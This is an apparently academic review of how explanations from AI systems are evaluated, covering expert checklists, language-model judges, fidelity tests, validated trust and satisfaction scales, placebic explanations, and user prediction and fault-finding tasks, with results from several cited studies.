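The goodness checklist of Hoffman and colleagues has seven yes-or-no items. The judge marks whether the explanation:

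- helps them understand how the system works
- is satisfying
- is sufficiently detailed
- is sufficiently complete
- is actionable, meaning that it helps them know how to use the system
- lets them know how accurate or reliable the system is
- lets them know how trustworthy the system is

Researchers or domain experts who did not create the system should fill in the checklist. Developers already know how their system works, so a cryptic heat map may seem clear to them. The checklist's items are similar to those on the satisfaction scale that Hoffman and colleagues wrote for users, but the experts can fill it in without working with the system first.

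None of the seven items covers whether the explanation is true of the system, and the accuracy item covers only how often the system is right. An expert who had no reason to suspect the bare ground might well tick all seven for Map B, so a checklist can't replace a fidelity test.

Checks without users can cover more cases than user studies. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, point out that participants in one of their studies saw only 14 decisions in a two-hour session, from an agent trained for 30,000 episodes. They recommend evaluating the *template* that generates explanations by running it on a whole test set and looking at the results together.

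One example is a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and explains each prediction with similar past cases. One explanation was meant to support the prediction "likely to reoffend", but it reported that 2 of the 8 matching people in the training data (25%) had reoffended, which is evidence against the prediction. The template could produce such explanations because it looked up similar cases, while the classifier made its predictions in a different way. These explanations were rare, so a user study with a handful of cases could easily have missed them, but they showed up clearly in a chart of the whole test set.

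Dodge and Burnett then consider a template that mentions only the matching people who did reoffend. It would never contradict a prediction, but it would hide the contrary evidence. Most experts would call this worse. A yes-or-no checklist can't show how much worse, and Dodge and Burnett concede that nobody can measure it.

### Language models as judges

Experts can't read a million written explanations, so many teams now have a language model grade them. For *ExCritique* (November 2026), Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque interviewed five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two PhD students about this practice. All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. The industry scientists said these were almost always the default for judging open-ended text, because their work moves fast and human ratings are often infeasible. The academics were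 more willing to pay for human ratings. One professor typically collects them for a small subset and compares them with the automated scores.

The interviewees had trouble trusting the scores. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score" and wanted to see how the system had obtained it. Another found the metrics subjective and vague. A third trusted a score if it matched their own judgement. That is a reasonable spot check, but it gives little assurance about the explanations nobody reads. In practice they read a sample, which one of them called "not very satisfactory". Only nine people were interviewed, and three of them had only judged related things such as translations and summaries, so the interviews are better evidence of why people distrust the scores than of how common that distrust is.

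Some of the scores in *ExCritique* show why the distrust is justified. The researchers had a model answer questions about images and explain its answers, and then scored each explanation from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- *Visual Fidelity* is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. (This is different from fidelity in the sense used so far, because it compares the text with the picture and ignores how the first model reached its answer.)
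- *Contrastiveness* is the support that the explanation gives to the chosen answer, divided by its total support for all the possible answers.
- *Concept Attribution* is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

In one case, the model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and some sheep as symbiotic rather than competitive. Its explanation scored a perfect 1.00 for Concept Attribution because it mentioned both animals. It supported both answers, with strengths of 0.915 for symbiotic and 0.995 for competitive, so Contrastiveness was about 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48. Visual Fidelity was 0.33, partly because a photograph can't confirm general knowledge about grazing. An explanation can also clearly support a wrong answer. In another case, the model was wrong about the concentration of two solutions, but its explanation scored 1.00 for Contrastiveness,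 and 0.50 and 0.75 on the other two measures.

Hossain and colleagues built a tool that displays the evidence behind each score. In ten minutes, 16 people found an average of 2.4 suspicious explanations or scores with the tool and 1.7 with a spreadsheet-style display. Nobody checked whether these suspicions were right, and the tool did not clearly change people's trust in the metrics.

Another approach is to train the judge on human ratings. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people rate explanations from 20 methods, then trained a network to predict the ratings. They compared its predictions with the most common human rating using rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relationship. On whether an explanation matched how the rater would have explained the label, the network scored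 0.50 and an individual rater scored 0.84. On whether the explanation was easy to understand, the network scored 0.25 and an individual rater 0.72. When the researchers tuned saliency maps purely to raise the predicted rating, the maps began to highlight spurious regions and leave out real ones. A developer who optimised for this judge would therefore get explanations that score well but mislead people.

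### Can one score serve every purpose?

Some researchers doubt that any score can measure an explanation's quality without considering how the explanation will be used. Liao and colleagues view an explanation as filling the gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand for a particular goal. That gap is different for debugging, auditing and deciding about a single alert. For example, an analyst with thirty seconds per alert may prefer a shorter explanation than an engineer or auditor would, even if it is a little less faithful.

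The desirable properties also conflict. A more complete explanation is longer. Similar images should perhaps get similar explanations, but if the classifier behaves erratically on similar images, a faithful explanation has to be erratic too. Any overall score therefore puts some users' priorities ahead of others', and it may omit what a particular user needs most. An analyst deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know how sure the classifier is, and in 2022 Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure whether an explanation conveys this.

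One argument for automated scores is that nobody can compare methods without shared scores. Kazmierczak and colleagues argue that user studies are costly and hard to reproduce, whereas an automated score can put saliency maps and lists of concepts on the same scale. The DARPA programme had difficulty comparing methods when it gave up its common problems. Dodge and Burnett add that designers make far too many choices to test each one on people, so many will get only an automated or expert check, or none.

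Both sides seem largely right. A deletion score computed the same way for every method compares the methods fairly on that test. The objection applies when researchers assume the winning method gives the best explanations for everyone. So the case for shared scores depends heavily on whether they predict anything about users.

### Do automated scores predict how people do?

Localisation scores, which measure how well a saliency map overlaps the object in the picture, did poorly as a check in early evidence. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), their correlation with the accuracy of people working with the AI was 0.22 at best. Localisation is also an odd target, because a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on bare ground would score badly.

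Kares and colleagues compared three popular saliency-map methods with 166 people, most of whom had little experience of such maps. Grad-CAM colours broad areas, Guided Backpropagation traces fine edges, and LIME cuts out whole segments of the image. Participants saw maps for three images of a class, such as a kind of animal, and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. Guided Backpropagation was best on four of seven automated metrics, including deletion area, where lower is better and it scored 0.07 against 0.13 for each of the others. But participants' estimates were most accurate with Grad-CAM, off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME.

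The insertion test did rank Grad-CAM first, but with only three methods, that could easily be chance. The fidelity tests also conflict here, since Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Within two of the methods, better deletion scores were associated with better estimates, which is some evidence for the deletion test, but this result is based on only twelve image classes.

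The three methods produce maps that look very different, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of fidelity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, solved this problem by simulating the AI. They showed 200 people wiggly curves that the AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys appeared elsewhere by chance, so people needed a heat map to find the right stretch. For some participants, the researchers shifted the heat map sideways so that it only partly covered that stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, everyone predicted the AI's answer on 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

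| Overlap with the true stretch | Average correct predictions | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Fidelity matters, at least when people have no other information. At 70% overlap, people's predictions were already close to chance, and a further drop made little difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even perfect fidelity was not enough for most people, as only 23 of the 51 who saw perfect heat maps got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right.

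This suggests using fidelity tests to reject poor explanations, not to choose between two good ones. The cutoff for rejection is hard to set because Baer and colleagues measured overlap with a known answer, which real systems don't provide, and nobody knows what deletion score would correspond to 70% overlap.

Common metrics for counterfactual explanations predict people's opinions poorly. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 85 such explanations from 167 people and computed seven common metrics, such as how many features the counterfactual changes. The best metric had a correlation of 0.31 with the overall rating, and the other six were below 0.1. One metric, the diversity of the changed features, correlated negatively with some ratings of explanations about mushrooms and positively with some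 about obesity. Combining metrics didn't help, since even the best type of prediction model did worse on average than guessing the mean rating. With at most 30 explanations per topic, the study could have missed modest relationships, but a metric good enough to replace human raters should have stood out.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* proposes a deletion-style test for saliency maps. The test filters out alterations that lead the classifier to unrelated labels, and its rankings matched people's preferences much more closely than existing tests' rankings did. But the placebic pension explanations might have scored as highly as the useful ones on a test that tracks preferences, since people were equally satisfied with both.

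## What do ratings of satisfaction and trust show?

An automated score that predicts people's ratings is only as useful as the ratings. The ratings are self-reports, in which people judge their own understanding, trust, confidence or satisfaction. They take a participant a few minutes at most, and in many user studies they are the main evidence that an explanation is good.

### Building a scale

Suppose an analyst rates the truck classifier's predictability as 6 out of 7. The analyst might mean that the classifier reacts to the same things every time, that it has been right lately, or just that the interface feels familiar. Researchers can't tell which from a single question, so they write several statements about predictability, ask people how much they agree with each, and average the answers. They can also check whether people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others,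 as they should if the statements all reflect the same thing.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a scale for how far people feel able to predict what a system will do. They went through these steps:

1. They asked 40 online workers what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict it. With the help of the answers, they wrote 60 candidate statements.
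2. Six researchers in AI and related fields rated each statement for relevance and clarity, which left 40.
3. Another 25 online workers put the statements into their own words and explained their ratings. Some described a neutral opinion but chose 5 out of 7, so the researchers gave every point on the scale a verbal label. Twelve statements were left.
4. Two hundred people rated the twelve after watching an imaginary classifier sort coloured shapes. The researchers kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give".

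The next check is reliability, or how consistently the statements measure whatever they measure. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If answers to each statement vary by about the same amount, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}},$$

where $k$ is the number of statements and $\bar{r}$ is their average correlation with one another. Six statements with an average correlation of 0.80 give an alpha of 0.96, which is what Schuff and colleagues found. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A high alpha is easy to get by asking nearly the same question six times, so it shows less than people often assume.

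Factor analysis tests how many separate things a set of answers measures. Schuff and colleagues meant to measure three: whether the user has seen enough of the system, whether the system behaves consistently, and whether the user can tell what it will do overall. A model with a single underlying factor fitted the answers well, and scores on the three correlated at about 0.9. People don't separate them much, so one average is enough.

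None of this shows validity, which means that the scale measures what it is meant to measure. Ratings of six statements about an attractive interface would also correlate with one another. One test of validity is whether scores differ between groups that should differ. The five versions of the shape classifier differed in the number of examples and in how contradictory their behaviour was, and the version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's scores. A harder test is whether people who say they can predict the system actually can.

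### Satisfaction, trust and curiosity

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) presents revised versions of the measures that Hoffman and colleagues drafted for DARPA's programme. Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale has seven statements, which users rate from 1 to 5 after working with the system. Six closely match items on the goodness checklist, and the other is that the explanation is useful to the user's goals.

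The trust scale has eight statements, mostly adapted from older scales for automation. Users rate how confident they are in the tool, how predictable its outputs are and how wary they are of it. One statement is "I can count on it to be correct all the time". An analyst who fully agreed with that about a classifier known for false alarms would trust it too much.

On the curiosity checklist, people who ask for an explanation tick their reasons from a list of six, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or having been surprised by it. The answers are most useful for deciding what the explanation should cover. If most analysts tick "why the AI did not make some other decision", a saliency map probably isn't what they need.

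The satisfaction scale has less evidence behind it than its popularity might suggest. Hoffman and colleagues showed nine candidate statements to 35 people at a DARPA meeting, who marked each as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If $p$ is the share who chose either of the first two, the statement's score is $2p - 1$, so zero means half the raters approved. Average scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the raters' background, while the recommended minimum was 0.50. Counting "useful but not essential" as approval is also generous. The researchers dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing. The 2023 version also lacks the statement about knowing when to trust the system.

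Alpha was 0.86, which is good, but the paper also gives an average correlation of 0.71 between statements. That would imply an alpha of about 0.95, so one of these figures may be wrong. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the scale and got a lower but still adequate alpha of 0.75.

To test whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference but, with so few people, not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly wrong, so a fluent explanation with no content might still score well.

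*Measures for explainable AI* adds no new figures and calls for more validation. Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale has since had a much bigger test. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of self-driving cars and chatbots, with one of each behaving well and one behaving badly. The bad car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot got basic facts wrong, such as the colour of the sky. Hoffman and colleagues' scale performed well statistically. An older, more popular trust scale did so only after the researchers dropped some statements and scored trust and distrust separately.

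This is solid evidence that the scale measures an attitude consistently. But the participants only watched videos, so the experiment didn't test whether people with higher scores would rely on a system more, or whether they would do so at the right times. The result for the older scale also points to a gap in the newer one. Only one of the newer scale's eight statements, the one about being wary, is negative, although distrust of a bad system is as important to an analyst as trust in a good one.

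### Do people who feel able to predict a system predict it better?

Schuff and colleagues ran the harder test of their own scale with another 200 people. They used a simple program that judges whether a sentence from a restaurant review is positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. Participants saw 20 sentences with the program's answers, predicted its answers for new sentences, and then filled in the scale. Some also saw how much each word mattered, shown as a heat map over the sentence or as a bar chart.

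The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was 0.05, or practically nothing. People felt more able to predict it with heat maps than with bar charts, although the two displays contained the same information and the display made no clear difference to their predictions. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people predicted it less well but didn't rate it as less predictable. (Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the study could have missed a small drop in ratings.)

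Schuff and colleagues do report that higher ratings on their predictability scale went with moderately better predictions in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust, time spent and several other factors. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. Schuff and colleagues count the first result in favour of their scale. The support seems weak, because one of the factors in the model was a similar scale whose scores correlated with theirs at 0.86. Someone who used the predictability scale alone would have only the 0.05 correlation to rely on.

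### Placebic explanations

The idea of placebic information comes from an experiment that Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published in 1978. Someone asked people at a copying machine to let them go first, giving either no reason, a real reason, or the empty reason that they had to make copies. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no longer helped when it was bigger. The psychologists concluded that people examine a reason only when something prompts them to.

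The same may happen with AI explanations, and a group that gets placebic ones can show whether it does.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried this with chess. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles about forks (one piece attacks two others) and pins (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one). When they made a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group got no explanation. Another got placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. The third got explanations the researchers call actionable because they contain something the reader can use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then attempted up to five puzzles without help.

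The score for a puzzle was $1/\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}$, so people scored higher when they used fewer moves and less time. After the researchers removed unfinished and careless attempts, 70 people remained in the test results.

| Explanations during practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

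For someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum two moves, a score of 0.129 means a time of about 30 seconds, and 0.102 means about 48 seconds. The placebic group had the highest score while the agent was helping and the lowest after it stopped helping. On the test, the actionable group clearly beat the placebic group, but its lead over the group with no explanations could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the content of an explanation matters, but not whether actionable explanations were better than none.

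Ninety-six people rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the agent, and how much the explanations had helped. None of these ratings differed clearly between groups. If anything, people without explanations were the most satisfied. With only about 30 people per group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, with 63 people per group, dealt with this better. The researchers counted the placebic and actionable groups as equally satisfied with the agent because a test showed that their average ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, though the result only just met the usual statistical standard. The test was inconclusive for ratings of how much the explanations had helped, and the actionable explanations may have rated slightly higher. So asking users whether an explanation helped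 might still be informative, even if asking whether they enjoyed the agent is not.

The pension ratings did track performance in one way. People who made smaller errors on the test were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 between error and rating) and thought more highly of the explanations (−0.32). This is weak support for ratings, because participants saw their error and their bonus after every test question and gave their ratings at the end. People who had just earned most of the available bonus had good reason to rate the practice highly, whatever the quality of the explanations.

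Other experiments have mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues describe a small study of a nutrition app in which placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones, and an image study in which people shown meaningless heat maps differed clearly in confidence from people shown meaningful ones. A plausible explanation for the difference is that people notice when an explanation looks wrong, such as a heat map that highlights an empty corner, but not when it looks right but contains no information. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a similar result for language models, in which people who saw explanations in isolation rated unfaithful ones as trustworthy as genuine ones.

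Even the description of a system can act as a placebo. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments in which 369 and 100 people solved word puzzles. They sometimes told participants that an adaptive AI was supporting them, but there was no AI. Believing this raised participants' expectations of their own performance, and the effect lasted after they had done the puzzles. A study that introduces one group's system as "explainable AI" and the other's as "the system" could therefore raise the first group's ratings before anyone has read an explanation.

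### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate how well they understand complicated things, such as cruise control, and often find out only when they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A 2021 study by Michael Chromik and others, cited by Shymanski and colleagues, found the illusion in explainable AI. After seeing explanations of individual decisions, people overrated their understanding of the system, especially if they didn't know the subject. Their ratings fell after they took a test on it.

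Explanations of single cases seem likely to produce this illusion. An analyst who sees the trucks highlighted in one alert learns something about that alert, but can easily mistake it for knowledge of how the classifier treats trucks in general. Nothing corrects this impression until the analyst has to predict what the classifier would do with a bus.

Ratings may be less reliable when people know the subject well. Schuff and colleagues suspect that familiarity kept people from noticing the noise in the review program. People can easily tell whether a review is positive, so participants could mistake their understanding of the sentence for an understanding of the program, which in fact labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. When the task was sorting coloured shapes into classes A and B, people had no opinion of their own about the right answer, and their ratings did respond to how predictable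 the classifier was. This explanation is a guess after the fact, since the two experiments differed in other ways. If it is right, analysts are at risk too, because they already know what trucks look like.

People can also underrate what helps them. Schuff and colleagues describe a study of university teaching in which students who worked through problems in class learned more than students who listened to a lecture, but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they took the effort as a sign of failure. People could also underrate an explanation that makes them think, and a developer who chose between explanations by their ratings would then reject the better one. Ratings also failed to track accuracy in an experiment where people had to identify a reinforcement-learning agent's goal.

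### Why keep asking people?

One reason to collect these ratings is that people may not use a system they find unclear, even if it would help them and its explanations are faithful. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach write in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* that how transparent people find a technology affects their trust, satisfaction and use. *Measures for explainable AI* reports that developers added explanations to early expert systems because doctors were unwilling to accept the diagnoses without them.

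*Measures for explainable AI* goes further and suggests that the most powerful test of a system may be how easily people adopt it. Adoption seems to be the wrong test of explanations, because the paper accepts in the same passage that many users may adopt a system because of shallow ones. High ratings are poor evidence that people should use a system, although low ratings are a warning that they may not use it.

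Trust is also an attitude, and behaviour is an imperfect guide to it. An analyst who distrusts a classifier may still follow its advice because there is no time to check it. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust. Behaviour is the direct evidence of whether people rely on a system appropriately, but their attitude probably matters more for predicting whether they would choose it again if they had an alternative.

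Ratings can also help to explain a behavioural result. For example, two analysts might both mispredict the classifier's output half the time, and their predictions alone would not show that one is aware of this while the other feels sure of being right. The second analyst is more dangerous and needs a different remedy, such as a few test cases with feedback.

In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues expected actionable explanations to clearly beat no explanations. They suggest that this didn't happen because participants were annoyed that the rest of the screen blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared. None of the nine statements in their survey was about annoyance or interruption. Even a single unvalidated question about annoyance would have given them some evidence for or against that idea.

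Most studies collect trust ratings once, at the end, although trust can collapse after an obvious error. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends having people rate a few statements repeatedly during the task, but warns that too many questions become a burden. It would also make sense to collect ratings before people see their test results, so that the ratings don't just reflect their scores. Having people explain the system in their own words before rating it should also reduce some of their illusion of understanding.

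## How can one test whether a user understands the system?

In the heat-map experiment by Baer and colleagues, 40% of the people whose heat maps had a 70% overlap with the true stretch agreed that they understood how the AI works, yet this group predicted its answers barely better than chance. To test what people actually know about a system, researchers give them a task that is hard to do well without a good mental model. They may ask people to predict the system's output, describe its rule, think aloud or find its faults.

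### Predicting the output on a new input

The most common test is a prediction task, which researchers also call forward simulation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a careful version with 32 undergraduates. One system judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test had four steps:

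1. Participants studied 16 examples with the right answer and the system's output, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the system's output on 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output on the same new cases again.

The score for an explanation is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. Without the baseline in step 2, the researchers could not have distinguished between what people learned from the explanations and what they learned by watching the system.

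The test cases have to be new because many explanations reveal the answer. LIME, for example, lists the words or facts that most influenced an output, and the version in this experiment also displayed the output itself. Anyone who saw this explanation beside a test case could have copied the answer. Participants also had to answer every question, because letting them skip some would have favoured explanations that cover only a few cases.

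Few of the explanations helped. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds and report 20 comparisons with baseline accuracy. Only two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, and an explanation that showed a similar known case raised accuracy by about 10 points in a second test, described below. Most estimates were uncertain by 8 points or more in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed real benefits.

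The procedure has two weaknesses. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict, so the test partly measures memory. Also, no participants studied the examples a second time without explanations, so any improvement might come partly from seeing the examples again.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In the second test, counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the system's output, then predict the output after a change to the input. For example, an analyst might predict whether the alert would remain if the boxes between the trucks were gone.

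In one of Hase and Bansal's cases, the system had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited sentence was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". According to LIME, "funny" and "moment" had counted strongly in favour and "sucks" only a little against, which suggested that the label would stay positive, as it did. Five of six answers were right with LIME or the similar case, up from three of six without either. Another kind of explanation gave a rule that the output would very probably stay the same as long as certain words were present. For a review of "a bittersweet film", the only word in the rule was "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word, so the rule no longer applied and gave people no basis for predicting the new output.

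Half of the edits changed the output, so someone who always answered "no change" would score 50%. A computer made the edits, and they produced sentences no real reviewer would write, which weakens the test. People may predict badly on strange inputs and still understand how the system treats ordinary ones.

Researchers can also ask about the direction of an effect. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a test of how well people understand an AI that scores loan applicants. Participants had to say whether the score would rise or fall if one value describing the applicant increased, and which single change would bring the score to 50. The second question seems harder because people have to work backwards from the output, but it is closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know. Participants answered from memory and couldn't look up the answers in the system.

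Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a short reason with every prediction. Confidence matters because it can rise much more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a language model's explanations raised people's confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

### Explaining the system in one's own words

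Researchers can also ask people to write down the system's rule. Baer and colleagues did this after their prediction task, and two graders independently marked each of the 200 answers as correct, incorrect or no rule. They agreed on 173 answers, or 86.5%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Chance agreement was about 47% here because most answers were incorrect, and kappa was 0.745. That is good but leaves some doubt about individual answers. The graders settled their 27 disagreements by discussion.

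Written answers can show why someone failed. Twenty-three people described the heat map but not the curve underneath, writing, for example, that the AI focused on the hot areas. They seem to have had trouble with the format of the explanation, which their prediction scores alone would not have revealed.

For longer answers, Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking the user's explanation and an expert's explanation into simple statements, then counting how many of the expert's statements the user also makes. Their expert explanation of cruise control contains six statements, one of which is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A user who mentions three of the six scores 50%. This score measures completeness but doesn't penalise false statements. It also counts details that users may not need, since a driver can know what cruise control will do without having heard of the magnet. A better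 score for end users would count only statements that affect how they should use the system, and subtract points for errors.

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work. If an analyst says "bare ground again, so it'll raise an alert", the researcher learns why the analyst expects an alert, which a correct prediction alone wouldn't show. However, transcribing and analysing the recordings takes a long time, and if an interviewer asks questions during the task, the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. Researchers can save time by instead asking people about their reasoning afterwards, for instance when they think the system would go wrong.

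Both methods can change what they measure, because people learn by explaining things. Participants who think aloud may form a better mental model than ordinary users would. It therefore makes sense to give the prediction task first or to different participants.

Hoffman and colleagues think that 10 to 12 participants are enough for these methods. If the quality of participants' mental models matches their performance, later studies could measure performance alone. That seems optimistic, because even a correlation of 0.5 between the two would not be statistically significant with 12 people.

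### Finding faults

People who understand a system should be able to say where it goes wrong. Researchers can test this by planting errors in an explanation and asking people to find them or, in a more demanding version, by using faults in the system itself. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened a model of hourly bike rentals by training it on a small part of the data. The model then made some implausible predictions, such as more rentals in high winds.

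Forty-two people practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong. Charts showed how each factor affected the prediction, and people could get help with them from either a chatbot or a page of written answers. They then predicted rentals for new cases without this help and answered two sets of eight multiple-choice questions. One set was about how the model behaves, and the other was about which values of a factor it was most wrong for. The researchers determined the correct answers to the second set by comparing the model with one trained on all the data.

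| Measure | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 99 | 121 (weakened model) |
| Questions about the model's behaviour | 48% correct | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about its faults | 33% correct | 17% (guessing) |

The chatbot made no clear difference. People did better than the model, but everyone had the charts, so the experiment can't show that the charts were the reason. Most people know that wind discourages cycling and could have corrected that error without help, which is why Kruschel and colleagues added the two sets of questions. They also told participants in advance that the model was imperfect, which probably made people more watchful than an analyst on an ordinary day. Scores on such a test may therefore overstate how many faults people would notice at work.

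### Is the user just solving the task?

Common sense causes an even bigger problem in prediction tasks. Suppose the truck classifier is right 90% of the time. An analyst who can identify every scene and assumes the classifier will agree would predict 90% of its labels correctly while knowing nothing about it.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) showed that people do make this assumption. Participants saw a photograph and predicted which of two labels an image classifier had given it. For example, the classifier had labeled a photograph of a barn as a flagpole. The classifier was wrong two-thirds of the time, and the researchers scored participants' predictions separately for its right and wrong answers. One group got no explanations, and another got similar example images and saliency maps.

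| | Correct predictions when the AI was right | Correct predictions when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone who knows every right answer and assumes the AI agrees | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Participants without explanations | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| Participants with explanations | 79% | 44% | 55% |

Participants without explanations scored the same overall as someone guessing, but their separate scores on the classifier's correct answers and its mistakes show that they weren't guessing. Explanations helped participants spot the classifier's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

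The overall score depends heavily on how often the classifier is right. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, people would score about 80% without explanations and 75% with them, so the explanations would seem harmful. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for the cases the classifier gets right and the cases it gets wrong. For an analyst, catching more mistakes may well matter more than doubting a few correct answers.

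*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) suggests how explanations might weaken users' assumption that the AI will agree with them. People compare the AI's explanation with the one they would have given, and the less the two match, the less they expect the AI to agree with them. For example, if a saliency map highlights a barn's weathervane and ignores the rest of the barn, users would have reason to doubt that the AI labeled the image a barn.

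One remedy is to balance the test, as Hase and Bansal did. The system was right in half of their cases, so someone who knew only the right answers would score 50%. Another is to choose a task in which people have no prior opinion, such as the abstract curves that Baer and colleagues used. This removes the problem completely, but it makes the task less like an analyst's work, where prior knowledge both causes errors and helps catch mistakes.

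### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

Marking users' predictions right or wrong works well when there are two possible labels, but badly when a system chooses among dozens of actions, because a near miss counts the same as a wild guess. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people predict four moves by an AI that plays a larger, 36-square version of noughts and crosses. Ten people got the first move right, three got the second, and three got the third. About nine in ten got the fourth, which won the game. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, the scores can't show whether one explanation was better than another.

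Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit based on the AI's own view of its options. Many agents assign a value to every available action and take the one with the highest value. If the agent takes action $\hat{a}$ and person $i$ predicts $a_i$, the *loss in value* is

$$LV(\hat{a}, a_i) = V(\hat{a}) - V(a_i),$$

where $V$ is the agent's estimate of an action's value. Zero is a perfect score. *Loss in rank* is how many places the predicted action falls below the chosen one in the agent's ranking. Suppose an agent values four moves at 90, 88, 40 and 10, and takes the first:

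| Predicted move | Agent's value | Right or wrong | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 88 | Wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 40 | Wrong | 2 | 50 |
| Fourth | 10 | Wrong | 3 | 80 |

A user who predicted the agent's second-ranked move understood its preferences almost perfectly, while one who predicted the fourth expected a move that the agent rates as terrible. Right-or-wrong scoring treats both predictions as equally wrong. Scoring by rank separates them, but it places the second move halfway between the first and the third, even though the agent valued it almost as highly as the first. Ranks are still useful when the values have no clear meaning.

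The other two measures simplify or combine the ranks. One turns them into school grades, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares, a B for the next four, and an F for anything outside the top sixteen. The other treats a group's predictions as votes, ranks the squares by votes, and scores from 0 to 1 how well this ranking overlaps with the agent's, with more weight at the top. Koujalgi and colleagues modified an existing formula, which gave only 0.57 to a group in which everyone was right, so that such a group scores 1. Because this measure gives each group a single score, it doesn't show how much individuals differ, which makes statistical comparison difficult.

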